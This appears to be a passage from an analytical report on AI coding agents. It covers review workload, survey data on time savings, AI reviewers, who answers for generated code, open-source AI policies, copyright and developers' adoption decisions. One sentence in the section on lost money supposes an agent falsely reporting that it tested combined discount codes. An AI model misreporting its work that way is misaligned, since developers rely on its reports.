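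These findings could all be true of the online shop at the same time. Its developers open twice as many pull requests, and the usual share of them are faulty. Reviewers fall behind, so releases increase much less than code does. Because more changes reach customers each month, staff deal with more failures. The engineer who has maintained the checkout for ten years takes longer to explain a change to the agent than to make it.

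### What professionals say about reviewing

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, with most of the threads coming from developer forums. They used language models to analyse a random sample of 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026, then worked out by hand how the writers thought AI affected review. The writers usually began with the volume of code, which agents can multiply while the number of reviewers stays the same. Most described reviewers either skimming or spending more of their day on review. Several found the extra reviewing tiring, including one who felt more drained after a few hours of reading generated code than after twice as long writing code.

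Besides the volume of generated code, writers blamed its tidy appearance, which can make reviewers less suspicious. Sands (2026), in *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, offers some experimental support from outside programming, reporting that reviewers were 22 percent less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished. Other writers said that nobody could explain why the code worked as it did, so the reviewer had to reconstruct its purpose before judging the result. Each check then takes more work, even if the number of pull requests stays the same.

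Some of these effects could reinforce each other. A reviewer who skims learns less about the program, which makes the next review slower or shallower. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test. Their sources are opinions, and they acknowledge that these overrepresent vocal early adopters, include some from companies promoting their own products, and may include text written by AI.

Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub data show that shallow review is not inevitable. In mid-2025, teams merged more than half of agents' successful pull requests without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to around 14 percent, about the same as for people's pull requests. But for 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the work was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5 percent of people's pull requests had no independent reader. Whether agents'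 work receives more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends are possible if teams require reviews more often but each review becomes lighter.

JetBrains heard a similar complaint from teams that use AI in their delivery pipelines, the automated systems that build, test and deploy software. The teams said that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026). Pogorelec gives no percentage, so the complaint could be common or rare. Of the organisations surveyed, 48.8 percent used AI for at least one pipeline task, such as diagnosing a failed build, but only 8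 percent ran it as a step within a build or test.

### Did time savings really collapse?

Survey results from Atlassian, which sells project management software, show that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 percent in 2025 to 26 percent in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss report on the same results, puts the 2026 share at 25 percent.

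The two surveys' samples differ. For Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), a polling firm surveyed 3,500 people in six countries, half of them software development managers or more senior. The 2026 survey covered just over 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders. The 2025 report gives a separate figure of 70 percent for managers, so its 68 percent may describe only the 1,750 more junior respondents. That would make the two groups more alike, but the report is unclear on this. The 42-point drop is far too large to be sampling error in groups of this size, though differences in who took part could explain some of it.

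The 2025 and 2026 questions may also differ. In 2025, Atlassian asked about hours saved on manual tasks across the whole working week, including searching for information and writing documentation. Respondents chose from bands of hours, and the 68 percent includes everyone who chose 11 hours or more. Neither news report gives the wording of the 2026 question. If Atlassian changed the bands or asked only about coding, the share would probably have fallen even if people were saving as much time as before.

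The 2025 figure looks too high. Only 1 percent of respondents reported saving less than four hours a week, and 22 percent reported saving more than 20 hours, half of a normal working week. A year earlier, 62 percent had said that AI tools improved their productivity slightly or not at all. In METR's first trial, run at about the same time as the 2025 survey, developers believed they had saved time when they had not. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because people became more realistic about AI, so it is weak evidence that the tools now save less time.

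In the 2026 survey, 87 percent of practitioners agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, while 65 percent reported extra work reviewing generated code. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, which supports the complaint that checking moves to other people. Inside IT writes that 72 percent saw more friction in their work than before AI. However, InfoQ reports that 28 percent saw noticeably less friction, so the 72 percent probably includes everyone who noticed no change.

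### AI reviewers

AI could help review code when people can't keep up. An AI reviewer reads a pull request within minutes and comments on particular lines, often proposing a correction. In Agarwal and colleagues' sources, supporters say these tools catch real defects, including security flaws that involve several files. Critics in those sources say the tools notice untidy style but miss faults that appear only under heavy load, and that they flag safe code as a problem.

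Developers also need time to check an AI reviewer's comments. If the tool leaves ten comments on a change and each takes two minutes to judge, checking them takes 20 minutes. The team recovers that time only if the human review becomes at least 20 minutes shorter or the comments prevent a mistake that would have taken longer to fix.

Developers act on many of the comments that AI reviewers leave on code. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied almost 55,000 such comments in 342 Python projects on GitHub and found that people had marked about 71 percent as resolved. This is an optimistic measure of usefulness, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. The researchers also cite a study in which 60 to 70 percent of AI comments remained unresolved, so the rate evidently varies widely between settings.

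Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments to find out why developers had not acted on them. The most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had chosen the design on purpose. An AI reviewer at the online shop might suggest accepting several discount codes because nobody had given it the one-code rule. Developers replied to only about 7 percent of unresolved comments, so their reasons for leaving the rest unresolved are unknown. They were most likely to resolve comments that included a specific code change and less likely to resolve long, complicated ones. This may be because developers prefer comments that are quick to check.

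Even useful comments from an AI reviewer may not shorten the queue for human review. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering work and supplied Chen and Stratton's data, reports on its own team's use of an AI reviewer. The developers who used it more than doubled their number of pull requests, and reviewers asked for 39 percent fewer changes. But each pull request took longer to get through, which Jellyfish attributes to the same human reviewers having more pull requests to handle. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of how much the team built, because users' pull requests were 82 percent smaller than those of non-users. Two pull requests of that size contain only about a third as much code as one from a non-user.

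Smaller changes are still easier to check, and a team can let AI review routine ones so that people have time to review changes to the checkout or customers' accounts. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' sources recommend this and expect it to reduce delays, whereas requiring human approval for every change would add to them. It works only if the team can tell in advance which changes are routine. It also has a drawback that measures of speed do not capture, because reviewing code is one way junior developers learn from senior ones and colleagues get to know each other's code.

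## Who owns and answers for generated code

An agent can write a change, an AI reviewer can comment on it and a busy colleague can approve it without anyone regarding the code as theirs. Developers often call this unclear ownership, but they may mean any of four things:

| Meaning | Question at the online shop | What usually decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who must explain and repair the discount code, and bear the consequences if it fails? | Team rules and the name on the pull request |
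| Stewardship | Who knows the code well enough to look after it? | Who has worked on it most |
| Credit | Who can list the work in a job application? | Custom and the record of changes |
| Legal rights | Who can stop a competitor from copying the code? | Copyright law and contracts |

A developer who writes code by hand usually answers for it, knows it well and gets the credit, while their employer normally holds the copyright. When an agent writes the code, the developer who opens the pull request may have to answer for code that nobody knows well. It is also debatable who deserves the credit, and there may be no copyright for anyone to hold.

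Confusion over whose code it is predates AI. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) points out that "my code" can mean code that a developer wrote, inherited, maintains or is merely expected to repair. Mixing these meanings can lead a team to the wrong remedy. Labelling a change as AI-generated clarifies the credit but doesn't explain how the code works. Putting one developer's name on the change makes that person accountable, even if they don't understand it. A vendor's promise to pay copyright claims doesn't help a team fix a bug that lets customers combine two discount codes.

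### What people feel they own

People who use AI to write code tend to feel less like its authors, but most still say they would answer for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* describes a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. The more the AI had contributed, the less the participants felt the code was theirs and the more credit they gave the AI. Their willingness to accept accountability for live systems changed comparatively little. However, they faced no consequences for accepting it in a study, and they might have felt differently after a real failure.

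In a student experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered on average 45 percent of their submitted code their own, compared with 81 percent for students who had worked without AI. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users would have named ChatGPT as co-author or main author. Only two ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, compared with half of the 26 students in the other group.

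In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 students used agents for both the specification and the code of a large project. Five agreed that the code reflected their ideas but did not agree that it was theirs. Four would have put the project in their portfolio even though they did not feel it was theirs. The median student had read 30 percent of the generated code before committing it. Some blamed the deadline and a target of 100,000 lines, which few workplaces would set.

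Professionals also disagree about credit. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) asked users of IBM's watsonx Code Assistant who had authored the code in four situations. 64 percent felt that they shared authorship with the tool when they had pasted in generated code and then modified it, and 40 percent felt the same when the tool had only contributed an idea. One respondent worried that crediting the tool would take recognition away from developers. Members of product teams in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) instead attributed ownership to whoever had set the goal and guided the process.

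People can credit an AI tool without making it responsible for the work. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) disclose that AI helped with their scripts and draft. They also state that the first author specified the scripts, then read, ran and corrected them before using their output, and that each author is responsible for his own part.

AI may also change whom developers feel accountable to. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) compared how software engineers experienced reviews by colleagues and by a language model. The engineers felt accountable to the team as well as to themselves when colleagues reviewed their code, but only to their own professional standards when the model did. This could weaken checking among people who mainly fear embarrassment in front of a colleague, but it would make little difference to someone who takes pride in good code. Respondents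 in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing generated code, and some gave legal exposure as the reason.

These studies record what people feel or expect. None observed professionals dealing with a serious mistake to find out who accepted responsibility for it.

### Who should answer for the lost money?

The discount function that ignored the one-code rule cost the shop £700 in a week. Suppose the developer had only glanced at it, seen its tests pass and opened a pull request, and the reviewer had approved it, assuming the developer had read it.

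The developer is the obvious person to blame, having written the request, had the chance to stop the change at any time, and presented it to a colleague as ready. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds that four prominent developers all leave responsibility for the outcome with the human. One of them, Armin Ronacher, treats every line as his own responsibility. But the marketing team had never told this developer about the rule, so someone writing the function by hand might well have made the same mistake. The developer was at fault for glancing at the code carelessly, but that did not necessarily cause the loss.

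A reviewer's job is to catch what the author missed, and someone who has not worked on the function may be more likely to ask whether customers can combine codes. But reviewers depend on what the author tells them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a change arrives without a clear purpose, evidence of testing, context or an owner. If the developer had written "I have not checked how codes combine", the reviewer would have known to check that.

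Sharing responsibility between the developer and the reviewer can make matters worse. Suppose a careful developer catches 80 percent of errors and a careful reviewer catches half of the rest, so 10 percent reach customers. If each relaxes because the other is checking, and each catches only 20 percent of the errors they see, 64 percent get through (0.8 × 0.8). A careful developer working alone would have let through 20 percent. This is a practical reason to name one person who must answer for each change, even when several people check it.

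The manager who set the pace may never have seen the code, but decided how much time people had to read it. The manager is also the only one of the three who can hire another reviewer or postpone the release. But a manager who sets a target for finished changes has not told anyone to approve them unread. The manager's share of the responsibility depends mainly on what happens to developers who miss the target. If they lose a bonus or risk dismissal, the manager has in effect chosen shallow checking.

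The vendor profits from the agent and is the only party that can improve it for every customer. But it could not have known the shop's rule, and the shop chose to let an agent work on prices. The case against the vendor would be stronger if the agent had falsely reported testing combined codes, because the developer would have relied on a false statement from the vendor's product. Even so, a good moral argument may not be enough to recover the £700, because software contracts commonly limit what a vendor owes for such losses.

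In this case the developer is the most answerable, because asking one question or admitting they hadn't read the code would have taken almost no effort. The marketing team should have written down its rule. If the developer had no time to read the change, the manager deserves much of the blame.

### Can people answer for code they had no time to understand?

The usual rule is that whoever submits a change is responsible for it, whatever tool wrote it. This rule is easy to apply because every pull request has a name on it, and it discourages people from passing unread code to others. The programmer Simon Willison, another of the four developers in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, describes junior engineers who hand their colleagues huge, untested pull requests. He calls this "a dereliction of duty as a software developer".

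The rule is harder to defend when the submitter has no real choice. If a manager expects 12 changes a day and each takes 45 minutes to understand, a developer with an eight-hour day would need nine hours to understand them all. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* mentions increasing reports of managers ordering employees to use AI for all their work, often under threat of dismissal. The Conservancy, a charity that supports free and open-source software projects, calls such orders unconscionable.

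Accountability consists of explaining a change, repairing it, and accepting blame or punishment for it. Even if the developer was short of time when making the change, the employer can fairly ask for an explanation and a repair, provided it now allows enough time for both. Blaming or punishing the developer is fair only if he or she could reasonably have acted otherwise.

A defender of the strict rule could reply that almost everyone is short of time, so if pressure were an excuse, nobody would be accountable. This is a good reason to expect developers to speak up before the change goes out. A developer who cannot refuse the work can usually write that the tests pass but nobody has read the refund code. The manager then has to choose between delaying the release and accepting the risk. A developer who hides the problem deserves more blame than one who warned a manager and was ignored.

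The rule therefore suits open-source projects better than many companies. Projects set no quotas for outside contributors, who can wait until they understand a change or not submit it at all. (Some contributors do have an employer who sets a quota, but the project cannot be expected to know that.)

### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects publish their source code under a licence that lets others use and change it. Anyone can propose a change, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept it. Maintainers cannot discipline a stranger who sends them bad code, so they have begun to write rules.

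*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) analysed 281 policies on AI use. 83 percent permitted or encouraged AI for code, and 15 percent banned it. Two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change, and 49 percent required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Only 43 percent stated that the contributor was accountable, but none stated the opposite. The researchers found a written policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories they searched, or about one in eight.

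Hora's *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions. The rise to 83 percent does not necessarily mean projects have become more permissive, because the later study covered more projects and used different categories.

The policies that Hora and colleagues quote differ a great deal:

| Project | Generated code | Disclosure and responsibility |
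|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | A person must sign off and take full responsibility |
| Deno, which runs JavaScript programs | Allowed | Contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request |
| Requests, a Python library | Allowed | Contributors must remove AI co-author labels and take "full ownership of every line" |
| Gemini Voyager | Allowed | Contributors need not understand every line |
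| NLnet Labs | Banned in code and documentation | A human must be the author |
| Zig, a programming language | Banned, along with generated prose | Not applicable |

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its policy on AI-generated code began at a 2025 meeting where senior maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a change. Contributors use that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, and only a human can legally do so. The person who signs must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. According to the documentation, maintainers also waste too much time on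 unverified bug reports and untested fixes.

An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. In October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the line. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they still want contributors to say how they made a change, but in the message that introduces the change rather than in the permanent record.

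Kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued that a community should state its expectations formally even if some people will cheat, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposed rules about which tools people may use and compared them to telling programmers not to use compilers. He expects contributors to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. His approach covers accountability, since somebody still signs every change, but it does not help a maintainer who wants to know, years later, which parts of the kernel a model wrote.

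Deno does not penalize AI use, but it rejects pull requests it suspects of undisclosed AI use. Hora and colleagues note that disclosure can alert reviewers to code that its submitter may not fully understand. It can also help reviewers look for text copied from a model's training data. But honest disclosure is hard to enforce. The FSFE (Free Software Foundation Europe) writes in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) that it is almost impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote a particular line. A project that rejects code on suspicion will therefore sometimes reject code that a person wrote. Penalizing disclosed AI code also gives contributors a reason to hide their AI use.

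Projects have different reasons for banning generated code. According to the FSFE, some leaders want to simplify the legal checks maintainers must make on each contribution. The Software Freedom Conservancy supports such bans because maintainers receive so many new contributions and have little time to read them. As in companies, a change can take minutes to generate and much longer to check, but in these projects the extra work often falls on volunteers. A ban lets maintainers reject generated code without studying it, but it also excludes contributors who would have checked their work.

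The Conservancy nevertheless asks projects with bans to turn these contributors away politely, and it calls full disclosure a "moral imperative" for anyone who uses AI. It argues that project leaders cannot make good policy without knowing how much people use AI.

Some projects limit who may contribute instead of what tools they may use. PocketBase has temporarily restricted pull requests to existing collaborators because of AI spam. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI-generated work and blocks their future contributions. More than a quarter of the policies, including some that allow generated code, also forbid AI-written comments and discussion. This ban makes sense if maintainers use conversation to find out whether contributors understand their changes.

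### Copyright in generated code

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image listing his AI system as the author, and the courts ruled against him. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. The ruling stands, but the Supreme Court's refusal does not set a precedent, and the case did not decide how much a developer must contribute to count as the author of code written with an agent.

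In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects a model's output only where a person has determined enough of its expression (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). A person can do this by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by supplying original work that remains visible in it. Prompts alone are not enough. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the office as limiting this conclusion to "current generally available technology", which leaves room for a different answer if users gain more control.

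The FSFE explains the reasoning by comparing generated code to a commissioned sculpture. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so the sculptor is the author even if the client gave detailed instructions. A developer who asks for a discount function likewise supplies an idea, and the model generates the expression. The same prompt can produce different code each time, which also suggests that the developer does not control the expression.

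By this reasoning, a function that an agent writes from a one-sentence request is probably not protected by copyright. If the developer creatively rewrites half of it, copyright can cover the rewritten half. Copyright can also cover the structure of the whole program if people designed it. The Copyright Office took a similar view of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting the author's text and her arrangement of the images but not the AI-generated images.

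How much a person must edit or direct generated code for it to have copyright remains disputed. In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) questions whether generated code clearly lacks copyright and points out that the best-known refusals all come from the United States. He cites Google's report that AI generates 75 percent of its new code. If none of that code had copyright, anyone could copy a large part of a very profitable industry's work. He suggests that the law may have to adapt, or that existing rules may already be flexible enough. The potential loss to the industry gives lawmakers a reason to act, but it does not show that prompting counts as authorship under the present rules. British law already treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though no court has yet applied this rule to a language model.

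For the online shop, losing copyright in some functions may matter little, because competitors cannot see its code. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are adapting by recording what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps confidential, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

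Open-source projects cannot protect their code by keeping it secret, and their licences depend on copyright. The Linux kernel's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The Copyright Office says that including generated material in a larger human work does not bar copyright protection, so LPAR goes too far in warning that nobody will be able to enforce the GPL on Linux without records of which parts AI wrote. A more realistic worry is that a company could copy the generated parts freely, or make the project prove in court which parts people wrote. The Software Freedom Conservancy advises against jumping to conclusions while so many legal questions remain open.

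### Generated code that copies licensed code

A coding agent can also generate a near-copy of a published function, and the business using it may then infringe the copyright of the function's author. The FSFE notes that infringement generally does not depend on intent, so not knowing about the copying is no defence. It adds that liability usually falls on the user who distributes the copy, not on the company that made the model.

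The best-known lawsuit over generated code that copies existing code, *Doe v. GitHub*, has not resolved whether such copying infringes copyright. In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. They had published code under licences that require anyone who copies it to include the author's name and the copyright notice. They claimed that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without this information, and that this broke a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing or altering it.

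The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. But the court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and could bring the case. Mullin (2026) wrote *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported this result, and welcomed the ruling as preventing a new kind of copyright liability.

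The ruling is narrow. The programmers had three claims left, one under the Act and two for breach of contract, and the appeal concerned only the first. None of the three was for ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not decide whether a word-for-word copy infringes. It also declined to consider whether the companies had removed notices when they prepared code for training. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not made clear enough that they wanted to pursue that argument.

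The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it in its defence against music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

Whether companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission is also unsettled. On 29 September 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that the legal research company Ross Intelligence had trained its AI on a competitor's material in a way not covered by fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing*, 2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI lawsuits to test the court's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross has since asked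 the full court to reconsider.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* made it harder to hold service providers liable for their users' infringement without proof of intent. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) describes the benefit for platforms that host code. It is less clear how much the decision would help a company whose own model generated the copy, since the company would have produced the copy rather than hosted a user's file.

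### What vendors promise to cover

Some vendors offer an indemnity, which is a promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output and to pay any resulting damages. Microsoft, for example, announced one in September 2023 for business customers of its paid Copilot products, provided they used the built-in safeguards. Terms differ between vendors and change over time, so a company has to check its own contract, including any limit on the amount covered and any exception for code it has modified.

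An indemnity moves the cost of a claim to the vendor but does not make the copied code lawful. A court could still order a shop to stop using copied checkout code, which the shop would then have to replace. A vendor's promise to one customer also does not necessarily protect an open-source project that later receives the same code. Volunteers who use a free version of the AI tool may have no indemnity.

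Vendors' terms often also assign any rights in the output to the user. In *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a discussion among users of the programming language Haskell, one participant asks how sound these terms are, worrying that a user who later breaks the vendor's rules might lose rights to code that a project has already accepted. That would depend on the contract. A vendor can assign only the rights it has, so if nobody holds copyright in a piece of generated code, the assignment does not create it.

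## How these problems shape decisions to adopt the tools

Adopting AI tools involves deciding whether to use a tool at all, for which tasks, with how much autonomy, and under whose rules. A developer at the online shop might let an agent write tests, ask a chat assistant to explain the refund code but change that code by hand, and keep every AI tool away from the live database. In a survey on how often developers use AI tools, this person would count as a daily user, even though worries about errors and access have ruled out much of what the tools could do.

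Employers and developers each make some of the decisions about adopting these tools. The employer chooses which tools may read the company's code, pays for them and decides who must review the results. Within those limits, the developer chooses when to use a tool and how much of its output to keep. They also face different risks, since a leak of customers' data mainly hurts the employer, while a developer who stops writing code may find it harder to get the next job. A low usage figure does not show whether employers refused to buy licences or developers chose not to use the tools. Only people who work alone fill both roles, and they made up 10.5 percent of respondents in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), up from 3.9 percent a year earlier.

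### Models of acceptance

Researchers often explain such choices with acceptance models, which they developed for workplace software long before AI could write code. The models link a person's beliefs about a tool to their intention to use it. Four beliefs matter most here:

- Expected usefulness is how much a person thinks the tool will improve their work.
- Expected effort is how hard they think it will be to learn, instruct and correct.
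- Fit with existing work is how well the tool suits the way they already do things.
- Social pressure is how strongly they feel that colleagues or managers want them to use it.

The Technology Acceptance Model of 1989 explained adoption using only usefulness and ease of use. A later model, UTAUT, added social pressure and practical support, and its successor, UTAUT2, added enjoyment, price and habit. The idea of fit comes from research on how innovations spread.

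Almost-right code can make a tool seem both less useful, if repairs take up the time it saved, and harder to use, because someone has to check every answer. These judgments can also change with experience. People who have never used an agent have to guess how useful it will be, but after six months of use they can judge by what it has done for them.

### Why developers in small Italian firms kept using AI

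Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, a study from May 2026, asked what keeps developers using AI after they have started. They first spent six months at Apuliasoft, an Italian software company with 45 employees that neither required nor promoted AI, where they interviewed 12 developers. They then surveyed 154 developers who already used AI at small and medium-sized Italian firms. For each problem the interviewees raised, the researchers judged which factor in the model it affected:

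| Problem | Interviewees who raised it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | 11 | Effort |
| Poor grasp of context in complex tasks | 9 | Effort |
| Over-reliance | 9 | Effort |
| Risks to privacy and confidentiality | 6 | Effort |
| Inaccurate answers | 4 | Effort |
| Poor or insecure code | 3 | Usefulness |
| Little help with specialised technologies | 3 | Usefulness |
| Wordy answers | 2 | Effort |
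| Only one solution offered | 1 | Effort |

Some of these judgements make sense. A developer who expects unreliable answers has to check them, which takes effort, and a tool that lacks knowledge of a client's private programming language is of little use for that client's code. But over-reliance and privacy fit poorly under effort, because a tool that leaks data or weakens skills can be very easy to use. The model has no factor for such risks. It also leaves out trust, as Calefato and colleagues acknowledge.

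In the larger survey, usefulness had the strongest link with the intention to continue using AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.476. If two developers differ by one standard deviation in how useful they find AI but match on the other factors, their intentions should differ by 0.476 of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Enjoyment (0.244) and ease of use (0.220) had weaker links. Employer support had almost none (0.042), perhaps because most respondents already felt well supported. Together, the four factors explained 65 percent of the variation in intentions.

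The survey tested whether people who find AI easy to use also intend to keep using it, but not whether concerns such as privacy make AI seem harder to use. It therefore does not show that any concern in the table led someone to use AI less. The link between usefulness and the intention to keep using AI may also look stronger than it is. In a preliminary analysis, answers about usefulness, enjoyment and that intention formed a single cluster, as they would if all three partly measured a general liking for AI. Later checks separated the three, but all the answers came from one questionnaire, which could still inflate the link.

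Calefato and colleagues had to drop social pressure from their analysis because the three questions about it did not measure one consistent thing. Its effect in these firms is therefore unknown, although their summary says that social factors played no significant role.

The Apuliasoft surveys show that people can notice a problem with AI tools and keep using them. After six months, three of the 17 respondents thought AI made their software slightly worse, but 15 used it more than occasionally and none reported slower development.

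### Where developers want help

Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, studied individual tasks rather than tools. In July 2025 they invited 8,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey and received 860 usable responses. For each task, such as fixing bugs or mentoring, respondents rated how much it mattered, how well it fit their interests and professional identity, how accountable they were for the result, and how demanding it was. They also reported how open they were to AI support and how often they used it.

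Developers were more open to AI, and used it more, for tasks that were important or demanding, or whose results they were accountable for. They were less open to AI support for tasks close to their professional identity, but used it more for those tasks too. A possible explanation is that developers who love programming enjoy a tool that extends what they can do but don't want it to take over.

Respondents used AI heavily for coding and testing and wanted it to improve there. They also wanted much more help with chores such as documentation and operations, but set clear limits on its role in work that depends on relationships, such as mentoring.

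*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, calls this pattern "bounded delegation". Developers wanted AI to take over the assembly work around their craft but not the craft itself. They set this limit even for tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle, so better models may not change it. One respondent wanted help with "everything" among the collaborative tasks except communicating with coworkers.

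These are stated preferences from one company in mid-2025, and developers may not act on them. In Greif's survey, AI wrote more than half of the code, which suggests that many developers hand over much of their craft when the tools are good enough.

### Does the risk of a task predict AI use?

The earlier calculations of when a check pays suggest a simple rule. Developers should use AI most where they can check its output easily and a mistake costs little, and least where checking is hard and a mistake costs a lot:

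| | A mistake costs little | A mistake costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Made-up orders for testing the checkout | A price calculation that the developer knows well and has thorough tests for |
| Hard to check | An explanation of an unfamiliar library | An emergency repair to the live database |

The 2026 Stack Overflow survey gives the rule some support. Among respondents who developed with AI, 67 percent used it to write code in areas they knew and 61 percent used it for debugging, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Developers can read familiar code quickly and can often test a bug fix by repeating the steps that caused the bug, but a command on a live system may do damage before anyone can check the result.

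However, the 20 percent figure may understate how willing developers are to use AI on live systems, because many never work on them. If only 40 percent of the respondents had done such work, half of those who had would have used AI for it. Some employers also keep AI tools away from live systems, so the figure may partly reflect company rules.

The rule fits the Microsoft survey less well, because it predicts that developers will avoid AI when they are accountable for the result, but those developers used it more. They may want a second opinion most when a mistake would count against them, and asking an assistant to check a payment function for faults is much safer than asking it to write the function. The risk therefore depends on both the task and what the tool does in it. However, Wu and colleagues' findings on safety-critical systems show that not all use on critical work is this careful.

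Developers also keep AI out of work with other people. Among the Apuliasoft respondents, 88 percent never used AI in their short daily meetings, and 71 percent never used it for general teamwork. A poor summary of a team meeting would seldom do much harm, and those present could easily correct it. Professional identity and relationships therefore seem to explain these limits better than the harm errors could do.

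### How much autonomy to allow

Many developers moved from assistants to agents in less than a year. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37 percent of respondents to an April 2026 survey used agents at work every day, compared with 14 percent in the 2025 annual survey. The share who used only AI tools that do not act on their own fell from 37 to 16 percent. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

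Senior executives (50 percent) and software architects (52 percent) were more likely than developers (40 percent) to use agents daily. Agents may seem more reliable to an executive who uses them to summarise documents or build a demonstration than to a developer who has to maintain the code they write for years. The two could therefore disagree about how much freedom the company should give agents.

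The Microsoft developers attached four conditions to the tools they wanted: firm limits on what a tool may decide, a record of where its output came from, a warning when it was uncertain, and no more access than the job required. Each condition addresses a problem the developers would otherwise have to catch themselves. For example, a warning of uncertainty would show a reviewer where to look in a long change, provided the tool's uncertainty matched its errors.

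Many tools already have such controls, but developers often do not know about them. Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, asked 56 professional developers about 33 possible settings. Respondents called a setting useful in almost 73 percent of their ratings, but knew of it in their own tools in only about a third. They especially wanted to see how good a suggestion was likely to be and to hide suggestions below a chosen level of confidence. The researchers work for JetBrains, which sells an assistant, and respondents could call a setting useful without giving anything up for it. Still, some developers may seem reluctant to give AI more work because they do not know that they can restrict it.

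### People who do not use AI

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 16.2 percent of respondents did not use AI tools for development and had no plans to, while another 5.3 percent expected to start soon. In the April 2026 survey, 21 percent of respondents used neither agents nor any other AI tools at work, up from 14 percent on a similar question in 2025. Because the respondents differed, the increase is weak evidence that more people had given up AI, but the figures suggest that a sizeable minority still worked without it.

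Acceptance studies usually exclude people who don't use AI tools, so they provide little evidence about them. Calefato and colleagues left out seven respondents who had never used AI at work, and Choudhuri and colleagues left out 24 with no AI experience. Studies of people who continue to use a tool are bound to make its problems seem easier to tolerate.

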